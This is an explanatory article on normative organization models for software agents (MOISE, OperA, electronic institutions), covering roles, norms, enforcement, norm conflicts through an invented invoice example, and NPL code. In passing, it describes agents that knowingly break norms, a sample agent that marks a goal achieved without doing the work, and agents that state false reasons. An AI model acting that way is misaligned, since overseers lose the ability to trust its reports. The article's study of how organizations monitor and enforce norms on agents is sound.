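# Normative organization models for software agents: MOISE, OperA, electronic institutions and their use for language-model agents in firms

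## Roles, norms and clashes in an artificial organization

A normative organization model formally describes an organization whose members are computer programs. The user specifies the organization's positions, what the holder of each position must, may and must not do, and what happens when a holder breaks a rule. The member programs are called agents because they perceive their surroundings and choose their own actions. Agents that interact in a shared environment form a multi-agent system. Since about 2000, researchers in that field have built a series of normative organization models, and the best known are MOISE, OperA and electronic institutions. They intended the models for hand-coded agents that did jobs such as trading in an online market.

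Many newer agents use a large language model to make decisions and call tools, such as a payment system. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare these agents with older ones and warn that developers of language-model agents may waste effort on problems that multi-agent research has already addressed. One such problem is how to set rules for an agent that somebody else built and whose workings are hard to inspect.

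### Why the rules moved out of the agents

Early multi-agent systems had no organization apart from the agents themselves, and any rules were written into the agents' own code. According to *From Agents to Organizations* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003), the standards and platforms of the time assumed that each agent could message any other, offered its services to all, and had to work out for itself whom to deal with and on what terms.

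This is tolerable when one team writes every agent, but it causes several problems when the agents come from many designers. Nobody controls who talks to whom, so each agent has to check its callers' credentials, and Ferber and colleagues point out that a fraudulent agent can easily exploit this. The agents also have to be very similar to communicate at all. Rules written into code are also hard to change. A firm that lowered its payment limit would have to find the old limit in every program that pays bills, including programs it did not write and cannot open.

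The remedy was an organization specification, an explicit, machine-readable description of roles, tasks and norms that the designer keeps separate from the agents' code. Boissier and Hübner (2009), in *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations*, stress that the norms attach to roles and groups, never to a named agent. In their example, any agent that adopts the role of student in a laboratory must write a thesis. If another agent takes over the role, it also takes on this duty, without anyone having to edit the specification or the agents' code.

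Ferber and colleagues add that the organizational level specifies what the organization expects of an agent but not how the agent should do it, a principle most of this work depends on. This level assumes nothing about beliefs, goals or intelligence, so a simple reflex program and an elaborate planner can fill the same role. But a designer who assumes nothing about the agents' minds also cannot count on them to obey, since an agent may misread a norm, or understand it and decide to break it. Boissier and Hübner allow for this by distinguishing the organization as specified, the organization the agents actually produce, and each agent's own view of the organization, which may contradict other agents' views.

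### The vocabulary, in one office

A role is a position in the organization that carries norms for any agent that takes it up. Ferber and colleagues include in a role the requirements an agent must meet to get it, the powers the agent gains and the responsibilities it accepts. Builders of language-model agents use the word more loosely. Bădică and colleagues describe "profiles", which range from a short role description to a full persona and guide the model's responses. Such a profile is part of the agent, whereas a role in an organization specification exists outside the agent, even when no agent holds it.

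A reception desk is enough to illustrate the terms.

- Role: the firm has a position called receptionist, whoever fills it this week.
- Obligation, a norm that requires something: the receptionist must log every visitor.
- Prohibition, a norm that forbids something: the receptionist may not take the master key.
- Permission, a norm that allows something: the receptionist may close the desk at five.
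- Sanction, the consequence that the organization attaches to a detected breach: a receptionist who takes the master key loses access to the building at weekends.
- Regimentation, which makes a breach impossible: the key cabinet opens only with the security manager's card.
- Enforcement, which leaves a breach possible, detects it and responds: the cabinet stays unlocked, and a guard counts the keys every evening and reports a missing one.

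In their survey *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, Santos, Zahn and colleagues find that norms always specify whether they oblige, forbid or permit, what behaviour they govern, and whom they address. Many models add conditions that switch the norm on and off, such as a date or an event, and some add sanctions or rewards. The behaviour can be an action ("pay the invoice") or a state of affairs ("the invoice is paid"). The difference matters because a duty to bring about a state is also met when a colleague does so on the agent's behalf.

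### Blocking a breach or responding to it

*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2006) explains the difference between regimentation and enforcement with three versions of chess that have the same rules but play rather differently. In a computer version, a player cannot move a rook like a bishop. On a real board with an automatic referee that never misses anything, players can make illegal moves, perhaps to distract an opponent, but the referee responds to each one. With a fallible referee, some illegal moves go unnoticed, and it starts to matter whether the players trust each other.

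Enforcement takes extra norms. Grossi and colleagues give an example based on organ transplants in Spain. The basic norm forbids the transplant organization to use racial data when it allocates organs. A check norm tells an inspecting authority to carry out random checks every two months, and a reaction norm requires a fine for a hospital that breaks the rule. But an inspector can skip a check, so the check norm may need enforcement of its own, and so on upwards. They put the regress in a formula:

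Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

Here S is the set of norms the designer wants to implement, Regiment(S) is the subset whose violation the system blocks outright, and the backslash removes that subset from S. Enforce adds checks and reactions for the remaining norms. If the system blocks every forbidden act, nothing remains to enforce. Otherwise the result is a new set of norms, which must also be implemented.

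Grossi and colleagues think one layer of enforcement is enough in electronic systems, because the designer programs the enforcer and can make sure it does its job. They concede in a footnote that an institution would lose this assurance if it hired outside agents as enforcers. A firm that used a language model as its enforcer would be in a similar position, because it would rely more on the model's judgement than on its own code.

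An organization may not want to block every breach of its norms, partly because blocking can be slow and clumsy. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service whose deliverer waits at the door until the customer has opened the parcel and confirmed the contents. No damaged parcel would get through, but hardly anyone would want the service. Breaches are also sometimes useful. Criado, Argente and colleagues note in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions* that agents may break a norm to try to make the organization work better.

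Some breaches happen outside the software's monitoring, which hampers both blocking and enforcement. Criado and colleagues encountered this problem in mWater, a computer market for water rights modelled on Spanish rules. Buyer and seller had to register a transfer within fifteen days, but a local rule left them to start the registration themselves. If they never did, the system had no record of a breach until another water user complained. Criado and colleagues therefore added a grievance procedure so that agents could report breaches the software had missed.

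Obligations are harder to regiment than prohibitions. A payment system can prevent a transfer by refusing it, but refusing transfers won't make an idle agent pay. The closest alternative is to make the duty a precondition for something the agent wants, as a web shop does when it ships goods only after the customer has agreed to the card charge. Criado and colleagues describe a mixed design in which a gatekeeper regiments the permissions and prohibitions that concern access to the organization, while sanctions back up the obligations. Boissier and Hübner think a program can detect an unfulfilled norm automatically, but that it takes reasoning to decide whether it counts as a violation and whether the violation deserves a sanction.

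### An invoice that the agent must pay and may not pay

All this assumes that an agent can comply if it wants to. Sometimes it can't, and an invented example shows how little it takes.

One agent in a firm is both buyer and budget controller. Buyers must pay every approved invoice within five days. Controllers may not pay more than €1,000 on any one invoice, even in instalments. When an approved invoice for €600 comes in, the agent pays it the next day and satisfies both norms. Then an approved invoice for €1,400 comes in. If the agent pays it, it breaks the controller's prohibition. If it doesn't pay within five days, it breaks the buyer's obligation.

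This is a norm conflict, in which complying with one norm breaks another. The usual test is whether it is impossible to comply with both. *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict* (Hill, 1987) gives a version taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. This version turns each norm into an obedience statement, a sentence reporting that the addressee has done as told. The norms conflict if and only if the two statements contradict each other. For the large invoice, the statements are "the agent pays the €1,400 invoice within five days" and "the agent does not pay the €1,400 invoice", which cannot both be true, however capable or willing the agent is. For the small invoice, the controller's limit yields no statement about paying, so there is no conflict.

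Payment breaks the prohibition at once, whereas non-payment breaks the obligation only when the deadline passes. An agent that does nothing therefore complies with both norms for five days, which gives the organization time to address the clash.

Regimentation does not remove the conflict. Suppose the payment system rejects any payment above €1,000 from a controller. The agent cannot break the prohibition, so it will miss the deadline. If the firm also sanctions late payment automatically, it will punish the agent for a delay that the firm made unavoidable.

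If the buyer's norm instead only permits buyers to pay approved invoices, the agent can leave the €1,400 invoice unpaid without breaking any norm. A permission requires no action, so it has no obedience statement and the test finds no conflict. Writers disagree about what to call this case. Santos and colleagues count a permission against a prohibition among the most common conflicts. They report that Elhag and co-authors call it an "inconsistency" and keep the word "conflict" for an obligation that meets a prohibition. They also report that Li and co-authors call it a "weak" conflict, and call the clash between an obligation and a prohibition a "strong" one.

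Hill thinks the test is too narrow, and permissions are one of his main reasons. He holds that two norms conflict when one interferes with the intended functioning of the other, whether or not anyone has to disobey. Munzer (1973), in *Validity and Legal Conflicts*, gives an example in which one rule forbids doctors to treat people they find injured on the road and another permits it. A doctor who walks past has obeyed the law, but Munzer says the rules still clash for that doctor if medical ethics and public policy both strongly favor treatment. The firm could have the same problem. If it lets buyers pay early so that they can collect discounts, the controller's limit defeats that purpose on every large invoice, and a record of breaches won't show the conflict.

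Hill seems right that an organization would want to know about such cases. But his test needs the purpose behind each norm, and purpose is not among the usual elements that Santos and colleagues list. Joint compliance is the more practical test for software because it can be checked from the norms and the facts. The €1,400 invoice fails that test under any interpretation.

### Finding the clash

In the example so far, the two norms are in direct conflict because they apply to the same agent and the same action, paying, but govern it in opposite ways. A program can detect this from the norms alone by comparing them and working out that they conflict for every approved invoice above €1,000.

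The clash is harder to detect if buyers must instead "settle the account" within five days, while controllers still may not pay more than €1,000. A program that compares the norms misses the clash because one uses "settle" and the other "pay". It can detect the clash only once somebody adds the fact that settling an account implies paying. Santos and colleagues give the general pattern of such an indirect conflict, in which an agent must do q and may not do p, and q implies p. Two obligations can conflict in a similar way if the agent cannot carry out both actions at the same time.

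An indirect conflict between norms exists only if the fact that produces it is true. If the supplier would accept returned goods in place of money, settling does not imply paying, and the agent can comply with both norms. A checker would report a false conflict if its database contained the wrong fact, and would miss a real one if the database lacked the relevant fact.

A designer can look for conflicts at design time, before the system runs, or leave the system or its agents to find them at run time. Conflicts are hard to spot at design time because neither role looks faulty on its own. Santos and colleagues describe a logic by Cholvy and Cuppens which assumes that the norms within each role are consistent, so that conflicts arise only when one agent plays several roles. The designer therefore has to compare roles in pairs and ask who might hold both. Boissier and Hübner call two roles compatible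 if the same agent can adopt both. A designer can prevent the invoice problem by not declaring buyer and controller compatible, though a small firm with one agent for both jobs may be unable to do this.

There is less guessing at run time, because the system has the actual invoice, amount and holder of each role, but there is also less time. Munzer distinguishes rules that conflict in themselves from rules that conflict on a particular occasion. The buyer's and controller's norms could coexist through a year of €600 invoices without causing trouble, and a firm that relied on run-time detection alone would first learn of the problem after the five days had started.

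Organization models differ in when the clash over the €1,400 invoice is noticed, who resolves it, and what happens to the agent in the meantime. The clash may be noticed when the designer writes the roles, when the agent takes on the second role, or when the invoice arrives. The designer, the organization's software, the agent itself or a human manager may resolve it. Meanwhile, the agent may be allowed to wait or may have to choose which norm to break, and it may be sanctioned either way.

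## MOISE: roles, missions and duties

MOISE, short for Model of Organisation for multI-agent SystEms, describes an organization by its roles, its plans and the duties that connect the two. The first version covered what each role makes an agent responsible for, how roles relate to each other, and how they combine into groups. In *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) found that this version had no explicit global plan and that its structure and its workings depended too strongly on each other. They extended it to fix these problems and called the result MOISE+. Later papers mostly drop the plus sign.

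Hübner and colleagues hypothesize that agents do better when their organization specifies both roles and plans, as a soccer team has both positions and rehearsed plays. With roles alone, agents have to work out a joint plan every time they want to act together, and the organization has nowhere to store it afterwards. Agents that are given only plans have no guidance when none of the plans can be carried out. Hübner and colleagues keep the two parts almost independent, so that a designer can change a plan without redefining the roles, and connect them through a third part that holds the duties and permissions.

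### A soccer team in three parts

The soccer team example appears in most of the MOISE literature, with small changes from paper to paper. The version here comes from *S-Moise+*, which presents software for running such organizations, and *Moise tutorial* (2010), both by Hübner, Sichman and Boissier.

The structural part lists the roles and groups. The team has a defense group and an attack group, and each role in a group has a cardinality, the minimum and maximum number of agents that may hold it. Defense needs one goalkeeper and three backs. Attack needs five middles and two attackers. The team as a whole needs one or two coaches and exactly one leader, who must belong to either defense or attack. A group is "well formed" when it meets all its cardinalities and its subgroups are well formed too. The goalkeeper, backs, middles and attackers already add up to eleven, so in a team of eleven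 players one of them must also be the leader. In the tutorial, Cafu is both leader and middle, which is allowed only because the specification declares those two roles compatible.

A role can inherit from another role. A goalkeeper is a kind of back, and a back is a kind of player, so anything the designer states about players also holds for goalkeepers. Links between roles determine who may know about whom, who may talk to whom and who has authority over whom. Authority over an agent implies the right to communicate with it, which implies the right to know it exists. The coach, for example, has authority over all players and may therefore communicate with them.

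The functional part contains the plays, which MOISE calls schemes. A scheme is a tree with a goal such as "score a goal" at the root and smaller goals below it. The designer states whether the agents must reach the smaller goals in sequence, reach them in parallel, or choose one. In the side attack, one agent gets the ball, then three agents move into position in parallel, followed by a pass, a run to the back line, a cross and a shot. The designer groups the goals into missions, and an agent that commits to a mission takes on all the goals in it. Each of the three missions in the side attack takes exactly one agent.

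The deontic part, named after the logic of duty and permission, states which missions each role may or must commit to. The first three columns below reproduce the table Hübner and colleagues published, and the last adds the goals from the tutorial.

| Role | Deontic relation | Mission | Goals in the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| back | permission | m1 | get the ball; go towards the opponent's field; pass to the agent committed to m2 |
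| middle | obligation | m2 | take a place in midfield; go to the opponent's back line; kick the ball to the goal area |
| attacker | obligation | m3 | take a place in the opponent's goal area; shoot at the goal |

A back may therefore take on m1 but does not have to. Once the team has started a side attack, all five middles have a duty to take on m2. When one of them commits, the mission is full and the other four no longer have that duty. The agent that committed may not try to reach its place in midfield until another agent has got the ball.

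Two features of this table matter a great deal for the invoice: every norm in it concerns commitment to a mission, and it has no explicit prohibitions. The modelling language only has norms about commitment to missions, so a designer can't use it to write "may not pay more than €1,000", which limits an action. If the table has no entry for a role and a mission, the role gives no right to commit to that mission.

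### From the specification to a running program

The designer writes all three parts in one XML file. In the S-Moise+ software, an agent called OrgManager read the file, kept a record of who held which role and mission, and accepted or refused each request for a change. Hübner, Boissier and Bordini (2010), in *From Organisation Specification to Normative Programming in Multi-Agent Organisations*, instead describe software that automatically translates the file into a much simpler language, the Normative Programming Language (NPL), and runs the result with an interpreter. They call the class of NPL programs that express MOISE organizations NOPL. They valued this approach mainly because someone can slightly change how commitment works by editing one translation rule, without changing the platform's Java code.

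A norm in NPL can only create an obligation or produce a failure, which is how the language expresses regimentation. Permissions need no construct because NPL allows anything that no norm blocks. A designer can express a prohibition in either way. In an example from Hübner and colleagues, nobody may submit a paper of more than 16 pages. The designer can make such a submission fail, or let it through and oblige the chair to decide whether to accept it. NPL also expresses sanctions as obligations on somebody to apply them.

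Their running example is a group with one editor and up to five writers who produce a paper together. One norm in the deontic part, n2, gives each writer a day to commit to mCol, the mission of writing the sections. The translation turns it into an NPL norm with these parts:

| Part | In the program | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | `plays(A,writer,Gr)` | agent A is a writer in group Gr |
| Condition | `responsible(Gr,S)` | the group is in charge of this scheme, S |
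| Condition | `mplayers(mCol,S,V) & V < 5` | fewer than five agents have committed to mCol |
| Condition | `not mission_accomplished(S,mCol)` | the sections still need writing |
| Bearer | `A` | the duty falls on that agent |
| Goal | `committed(A,mCol,S)` | the agent must bring about its own commitment |
| Deadline | now + 1 day | counted from the moment the conditions hold |

The interpreter turns the original norm about a role into an obligation on an agent by looking up who holds the role at that moment.

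Suppose a writer joins at nine on Monday morning. All the conditions hold, so the interpreter creates an obligation in the state "active", with a deadline of nine on Tuesday. If the writer commits on Monday afternoon, the obligation becomes "fulfilled". If the writer has not committed by the deadline, it becomes "unfulfilled". If five other agents commit first, the conditions no longer all hold, and the obligation becomes "inactive" without any action by the writer.

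The translation adds a general norm to every scheme that obliges a committed agent to achieve each goal in its mission by that goal's deadline. This duty arises only when enough agents have committed to the scheme's missions and the earlier goals are complete. In an example from *Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013), a formal description of release 0.7, the writers have seven days for their sections, starting only once the editor has finished the title, abstract and section headings.

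If a writer misses the first deadline, another norm gives the editor three hours to commit to a mission whose goal is to sanction the writer. The editor may break this norm too, which is the regress that Grossi and colleagues describe.

The current NPL documentation from moise-lang, the developers' project on GitHub, describes a more direct way to write sanctions. A designer can attach sanction rules to an obligation, which the interpreter evaluates when the obligation ends as fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive. Each rule has its own condition and names an agent and a sanction, such as a fine of 100 for Bob. The interpreter only produces the fact that Bob is due a fine, so an agent or another part of the system has to collect it. The newer syntax also separates the condition that creates an obligation from the condition that keeps it alive, and it accepts an event as a deadline, so an agent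 might have to act before a room is full.

The interpreter runs inside organisational artifacts, shared software objects that agents use to adopt roles, commit to missions and report goals as achieved. These artifacts run on CArtAgO, a platform for programming the environment that agents share. MOISE, CArtAgO and the agent programming language Jason make up the JaCaMo platform. A 2015 tutorial at IJCAI, an AI conference, taught agent, environment and organization programming as three parts of one method. Agents read the original specification and the list of current obligations, but never the NPL program. Their own code determines how they respond to an obligation.

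### What the platform blocks and what it only reports

When an agent requests a change, such as a new role, the artifact first saves a copy of the organization's current state. It then makes the change and runs the interpreter on the result. If any norm produces a failure, the artifact restores the copy and reports the failure to the agent. Otherwise the change stands, and the artifact updates the list of obligations.

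By default, Hübner's specification blocks an agent that tries to:

- adopt a role that the group lacks, or one that already has its maximum number of holders;
- adopt a role that is incompatible with one it already holds in the same group;
- commit to a mission that none of its roles permits, or one that is already full;
- leave a mission before the agents have achieved its goals;
- report a goal as achieved when earlier goals are still open, or when it has not committed to that goal.

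The designer can have the platform report any of these violations instead of blocking it. In the paper-writing example, the platform lets an agent take two incompatible roles, and the editor then has 30 minutes to commit to the sanctioning mission. Neglected duties are harder to block, so the platform marks the obligation as unfulfilled, and any response depends on the norms the designer has written for that case.

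Authority links fall outside both groups. Hübner and colleagues say that S-Moise+ does not ensure that agents respect these links, and that doing so would probably require changing how the agents reason. For example, an attacker can ignore every instruction from a coach who has formal authority over it.

All the blocked operations are changes to the organization's own records. The artifact can block an agent from committing to the mission of paying an invoice, but it can't stop the agent from making a bank transfer through another tool. According to Boissier and Hübner, a designer can also regiment access to a resource by linking the organizational artifacts to the artifacts through which agents reach it. A firm would need such a link for its payment system, and would have to make sure that the agent had no other way to pay.

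The platform does not check the work itself. When an agent reports that it has achieved a goal, the artifact checks only whether the agent had committed to the goal and whether the goal's turn had come. In the tutorial, the sample agent that should write the paper's conclusion prints "Writing the conclusion!" and sets the goal to satisfied. The scheme then moves on to the next goal, although no conclusion exists. This is harmless in a demonstration, but in a firm the accuracy of the record of paid invoices would depend on the agents' honesty, unless the firm confirmed the payments with its bank.

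### Keeping the buyer and the controller apart

The main protection that MOISE offers against clashes between roles is compatibility, which takes effect when an agent tries to adopt a second role. In Hübner's specification, each group has a function *compat* that gives, for every role, the set of roles that go with it. An agent that already holds role ρ in a group may adopt another role ρ′ in that group only if

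ρ′ ∈ compat(ρ)

Every role is compatible with itself. Any two different roles are incompatible unless the designer declares them compatible or their compatibility follows from other declarations, so by default an agent cannot hold both roles in a pair the designer forgot.

In the invoice example, an accounts group could have the roles buyer and controller, and a scheme for each approved invoice. The scheme has a single goal, "invoice paid", with a deadline of five days. The goal belongs to a mission called mPay, which buyers must commit to. The designer does not declare buyer and controller compatible, so if a controller asks to become a buyer, the artifact rejects the request. When the €1,400 invoice arrives, no agent has both the duty to pay and the controller's limit, so the clash cannot occur.

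But this agent can't pay the €600 invoice either, although the two roles don't conflict over it, because compatibility applies to whole roles, regardless of an invoice's amount. This matters little in a firm with many agents, since another buyer will pay the €600. The restriction is also familiar, as many firms want different people to spend money and to control spending.

If the accounts group needs at least one buyer and at least one controller, a firm with only one agent can never make the group well formed, because the agent can fill only one of the roles. A group that isn't well formed cannot take charge of a scheme, so nobody has a duty to pay anything. Keeping the roles separate avoids a conflict over large invoices, but here it leaves the organization unable to handle any invoice. The firm could set the minimum number of controllers to zero, but then it would have no controller.

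A more careful designer could divide the buyer role by amount. One role would pay invoices up to €1,000 and be compatible with the controller role, while another would pay larger invoices and be incompatible with it. The agent could then pay the €600 invoice as small-invoice buyer, and another agent would have to pay the €1,400 one. This works if the designer can foresee where the norms conflict and divide the roles exactly there. If the limit later changed to €800, the roles would have to be redefined.

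The designer would also have to watch a side effect of the formal rule, which makes compatibility transitive:

if ρ ∈ compat(ρ′) and ρ′ ∈ compat(ρ″), then ρ ∈ compat(ρ″)

Suppose the firm has a third role, clerk, and somebody declares it compatible with both buyer and controller, in both directions. Buyers may then also be controllers, which removes the separation between the two roles even though nobody declared them compatible. The same would happen if the firm declared its small-invoice and large-invoice buyers compatible with each other.

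The software may not always have followed this rule. In the soccer team, leader and back are compatible in both directions. Leader is therefore also compatible with goalkeeper, since a goalkeeper is a kind of back, and by transitivity a back should be able to become goalkeeper. Yet Hübner and colleagues report in their tutorial that the simulator rejects this change when a back called Edmilson attempts it. Rejection is the safer result, but a firm that relies on compatibility to separate duties should test its own version of the software rather than trust the formula.

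A larger gap concerns roles in different groups. S-Moise+ compared a new role with the roles an agent already held in other groups. In the tutorial, for example, Cafu is a middle in the attack group and may not become leader in the defense group, because those roles are compatible only within a single group. But in the 2013 specification, Hübner lists compatibility between groups as something still to add, and the norm that checks compatibility compares only roles in the same group. Many firms would put buyers in a purchasing group and controllers in a finance group, and under that norm one agent could join both without triggering a failure.

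Cardinality can also help, though less directly. If mPay has room for only one agent and the firm has a second buyer who is not a controller, the clash disappears once the second buyer commits, because the mission is then full and the first agent's obligation to commit becomes inactive. But nothing guarantees that the second buyer will commit first. If the agent with both roles does, the default rule against leaving an unfinished mission keeps it in mPay.

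### When one agent holds both roles

Suppose the firm does declare the two roles compatible, perhaps because it has only one agent. When the €1,400 invoice arrives, the agent becomes obliged to commit to mPay. The effect of the controller's limit then depends on how the designer has expressed it.

In the modelling language, the designer can prohibit controllers from committing to mPay only by default, by giving the role no right to do so. But the platform blocks a commitment only if none of the agent's roles carries the right. Since the agent is also a buyer, it can commit and pay the €1,400, and no violation is recorded. The platform also reports no conflict, because under its norms there is none. In MOISE, an agent has the combined rights of all its roles. This suits a soccer team, where a leader who is also a middle should be able to do what middles do. In a firm, it nearly defeats the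 purpose of a controller, because the limit stops binding the agent just when the agent gains the power to spend.

To make the limit bind, the designer has to go below the modelling language and write it in NPL, which can express norms that the modelling language cannot. An invented norm in the 2010 notation might read:

```
norm limit: plays(A,controller,Gr) & paid(A,Inv,Total) & Total > 1000
   -> fail(limit(A,Inv)).
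```

`Total` is the sum agent A has paid on the invoice so far, including any instalments. If the firm has linked its payment system to the artifact, any payment that takes the total above €1,000 now fails, and the artifact restores the earlier state. The obligation to pay stays active, so the agent still misses the deadline. The interpreter has applied both norms correctly, but no step in its procedure connects the blocked payment with the missed deadline.

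The newer sanction rules could at least prevent an unfair sanction for the delay. Since each rule has its own condition, the designer could exempt any agent that is a controller when the invoice exceeds €1,000. The invoice would remain unpaid and the obligation unfulfilled, but the agent would not be fined. The designer could also curtail the obligation by hand, by writing in the exception so that the obligation never arises for such an agent.

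Two obligations can also conflict. Say the firm drops the limit and instead obliges controllers to return every invoice above €1,000 to the supplier unpaid within five days. The agent now has to pay the invoice and also send it back unpaid. None of the published procedures would detect the conflict. For NPL, Hübner and colleagues assume that the norms are consistent and leave it to "either the programmer or program generator" to ensure this. Their own generator doesn't, at least under the translation rules they give, which turn norms into code one by one. S-Moise+ has a procedure that finds all the missions an agent must commit to. It goes through the agent's roles, then the schemes for which each role's group is responsible, and lists every obligatory mission. The agent receives every mission on the list, even if two of them cannot both succeed.

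The 2010 design makes such clashes harder to detect across groups and schemes. The software produces a separate NPL program for each type of group and each type of scheme, and every artifact runs its own interpreter. A scheme's interpreter receives facts about who holds which role and about the commitments and goals in its own scheme. If paying belongs to one scheme and returning invoices to another, each interpreter has only one of the two obligations. The developers chose this design so that no central program has to manage the whole organization, and it does this well, but any search for conflicts would need a component that reads all the programs together.

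The agents would have to resolve this themselves, and the sample agents don't show how. The tutorial includes a simple agent that always does what the organization needs and has no goals of its own, so Hübner and colleagues conclude that its goals cannot conflict. Its program also assumes that it holds only one role. An agent with two roles can have conflicting goals that all come from the organization, and this agent would pursue whichever goal it found first.

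MOISE+ let a designer rank missions for an agent with too much to do. An agent with a right to two missions must then carry out the preferred one first. In the 2002 paper by Hübner and colleagues, the team prefers attacking to substituting a player. The firm could likewise rank returning the invoice above paying it, but this would settle only the order. After the agent returns the invoice, the duty to pay remains in force, and the deadline passes. The ranking also does not cover a limit on payments, because a limit is not a mission. Hübner lists preferences among missions as still missing from the 2013 specification, although the tutorial's XML file for the paper-writing group contains some.

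A formal semantics might offer a way to find clashes before the system runs. In *Formalizing organizational constraints*, Van Riemsdijk, Hindriks and colleagues (2010) express the constraints of MOISE+ in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over the course of a run. They want to establish what each constraint requires of an agent, and they find that several readings are sometimes possible. For example, the duty to commit to a mission could either persist or end once other agents have achieved the mission's goals. Hübner and colleagues adopted from them the reading on which the duty ends, so the NPL norm for writers includes the condition that the sections still need writing.

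The choice of reading affects whether norms conflict. If a second buyer has already paid the €1,400, an agent under a persistent duty would still have to commit to paying it, but under the adopted reading the agent no longer has that duty. A checker working from an ambiguous specification could therefore report conflicts that never happen or miss real ones.

Once the readings are fixed, the invoice clash is easy to state in this logic. Let *p* stand for the payment of the €1,400 and *d* for the passing of the deadline. The buyer's duty is that *d* does not happen until *p* has happened, written (¬*d*) U *p*, where U means "until" and requires that *p* eventually occur. The controller's limit is that *p* never happens, written G ¬*p*, where G means "always". No run satisfies both formulas, because the first requires a payment and the second rules it out. A standard satisfiability checker,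 a program that tests whether any run fits a set of formulas, would find this conflict at design time. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues offer their semantics as a foundation for agents that understand how to function in a MOISE+ organization, rather than for detecting such conflicts, and someone would still have to translate a firm's norms and invoice amounts into formulas like these.

At run time, a designer can write a detector for a particular clash in NPL itself, because a norm's condition may refer to the state of another obligation. Another invented norm shows how:

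```
norm clash: active(obligation(A,_,achieved(S,invoice_paid,A),_)) &
            plays(A,controller,_) & amount(S,V) & V > 1000
   -> obligation(manager,clash,decided(S),`now`+`1 day`).
```

When a controller acquires a duty to pay an invoice above €1,000, a manager acquires a duty to decide within a day what to do about it. That leaves four of the five days to act on the decision. Hübner and colleagues say such chains of norms are possible but need further experiment. The detector also finds only the clash its author had in mind, so it would miss a buyer's duty to "settle the account".

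## OperA: contracts between agents and the organization

In OperA, an agent can negotiate a role's norms before adopting the role, whereas in MOISE it takes on the norms as the designer wrote them. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist then at Utrecht University, set out OperA in her 2004 doctoral thesis, after publishing an early version with colleagues.

That early version, *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002), starts from a business that relies on agents built by other people. The business has its own aims and needs stable, predictable behaviour, which may not emerge if each agent pursues its own goals. Because the business can't see inside the agents, it can't dictate how they work and can influence them only through norms, rules and sanctions.

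Dignum's solution resembles employment. A company and an employee agree on a job and its conditions, and the company can penalize the employee for breaking the agreement, but the employee decides much of how to do the job.

### Three models

OperA separates what the organization wants, what each agent has agreed to do, and what the agents arrange among themselves. *Organizing Multiagent Systems* (Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum) illustrates this with an academic conference.

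The organizational model contains the roles and scenes. In a conference, for example, a reviewer's objective is to have each assigned paper reviewed, and its sub-objectives include reading the paper and writing a report. The role gives the reviewer the right to use the conference software, and its norms oblige the reviewer to finish before the deadline and to refuse papers by direct colleagues. Reviewer is an external role, open to agents from outside. Institutional roles keep the organization running, and the designer usually builds the agents that fill them. The model also records which roles depend on each other. The chair depends on reviewers to get papers reviewed, and may delegate the work in a hierarchy, request it in a network, or invite bids for it in a market.

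The social model records which agent holds which role, and on what terms. Each social contract has three parts:

⟨a, r, CC⟩

Here a is the agent, r is the role and CC is a set of extra clauses. Anne accepts the reviewer role as written, so her contract has no extra clauses. Bob negotiates a clause that he will review three papers instead of the usual five. If a role leaves nothing to negotiate, the contract works like a fixed software interface, as Dignum, Vázquez-Salceda and Dignum point out in *A Model of Almost Everything*.

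The interaction model contains the agreements agents make for a particular scene. An interaction contract lists the agents, the scene, any extra clauses and the protocol, which is the sequence of messages they will use. In one example, the agents add a clause about papers whose reviews don't arrive in time. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues say this clause obliges the chair to accept such papers, but the clause they print only permits it. The discrepancy is minor in an example, but in a live contract it would determine whether a chair who rejected an unreviewed paper had broken a norm.

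### Landmarks in an approval process

A scene script in OperA consists mainly of landmarks, which are states that the interaction must reach, and the order in which it must reach them. Suppose a firm has this script for approving a new laptop:

- L1: the employee's request is on file.
- L2: the line manager has confirmed that the employee needs the laptop.
- L3: the budget officer has confirmed that there is money for it.
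- L4: the employee has received a decision, by Friday.

L1 comes first and L4 last, while L2 and L3 can come in either order. The manager may question the employee, inspect the old laptop or ask a colleague, and the budget officer may look at a spreadsheet or telephone the accounts department. The number of messages can also vary. Any of these routes satisfies the script, which is why Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues describe landmarks as representing a family of protocols. An electronic institution, by comparison, fixes which messages an agent may send at each point.

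The designer can reduce this freedom by adding landmarks. If the script also requires quotations from three suppliers, the agents can no longer just order from the usual shop. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues warn against refining objectives too far, because an agent that can follow only one procedure becomes an ordinary program, unable to react when circumstances change.

Too few landmarks can also be a problem, because a manager that confirms every request without reading it still reaches L2. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues discuss a similar problem with reviewers, who should judge papers only on quality. They suggest that the organization require reviewers to state objective reasons, because nobody can observe the grounds on which an agent decides. The firm could also require its managers to give reasons, which it could then inspect, although an agent may state a reason that played no part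 in its decision.

The agents' protocol still has to pass through every landmark in the right order. In 2005, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues were still working on ways for agents to negotiate protocols automatically and for software to check them against the landmarks. In their example, the designer drew up the protocol by hand.

### From a statute to a procedure

Norms in laws and statutes are often too vague for a program to check. Designers therefore turn them into procedures, but unless they record the steps in between, it is hard to find what to change when a law changes. HARMONIA, a framework for highly regulated organizations, links each procedure to the norms it is derived from. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues combined it with OperA to form OMNI, the Organizational Model for Normative Institutions.

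OMNI has three levels. The abstract level contains the organization's statutes, which state its objectives, its values and its context, meaning the other organizations whose rules affect it. The concrete level contains norms, roles and landmarks. The implementation level contains the agents, their contracts and their procedures. Each level has an ontology, a shared vocabulary with defined relations between terms. The designer uses it to connect a word such as "disseminate", which no agent can carry out directly, with actions that agents can perform.

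Their main example is CARREL, a system of agents for allocating organs and tissue in Spain. The statutes of the national transplant organization promise an appropriate distribution of organs, and the designer refines this value step by step:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Value | The distribution of organs should be appropriate. |
| Abstract norm | The transplant organization must distribute organs appropriately. |
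| Abstract norm, refined by Spanish law | It must ensure the quality of organs. |
| Concrete norm | It must do this before assigning an organ to a patient. |
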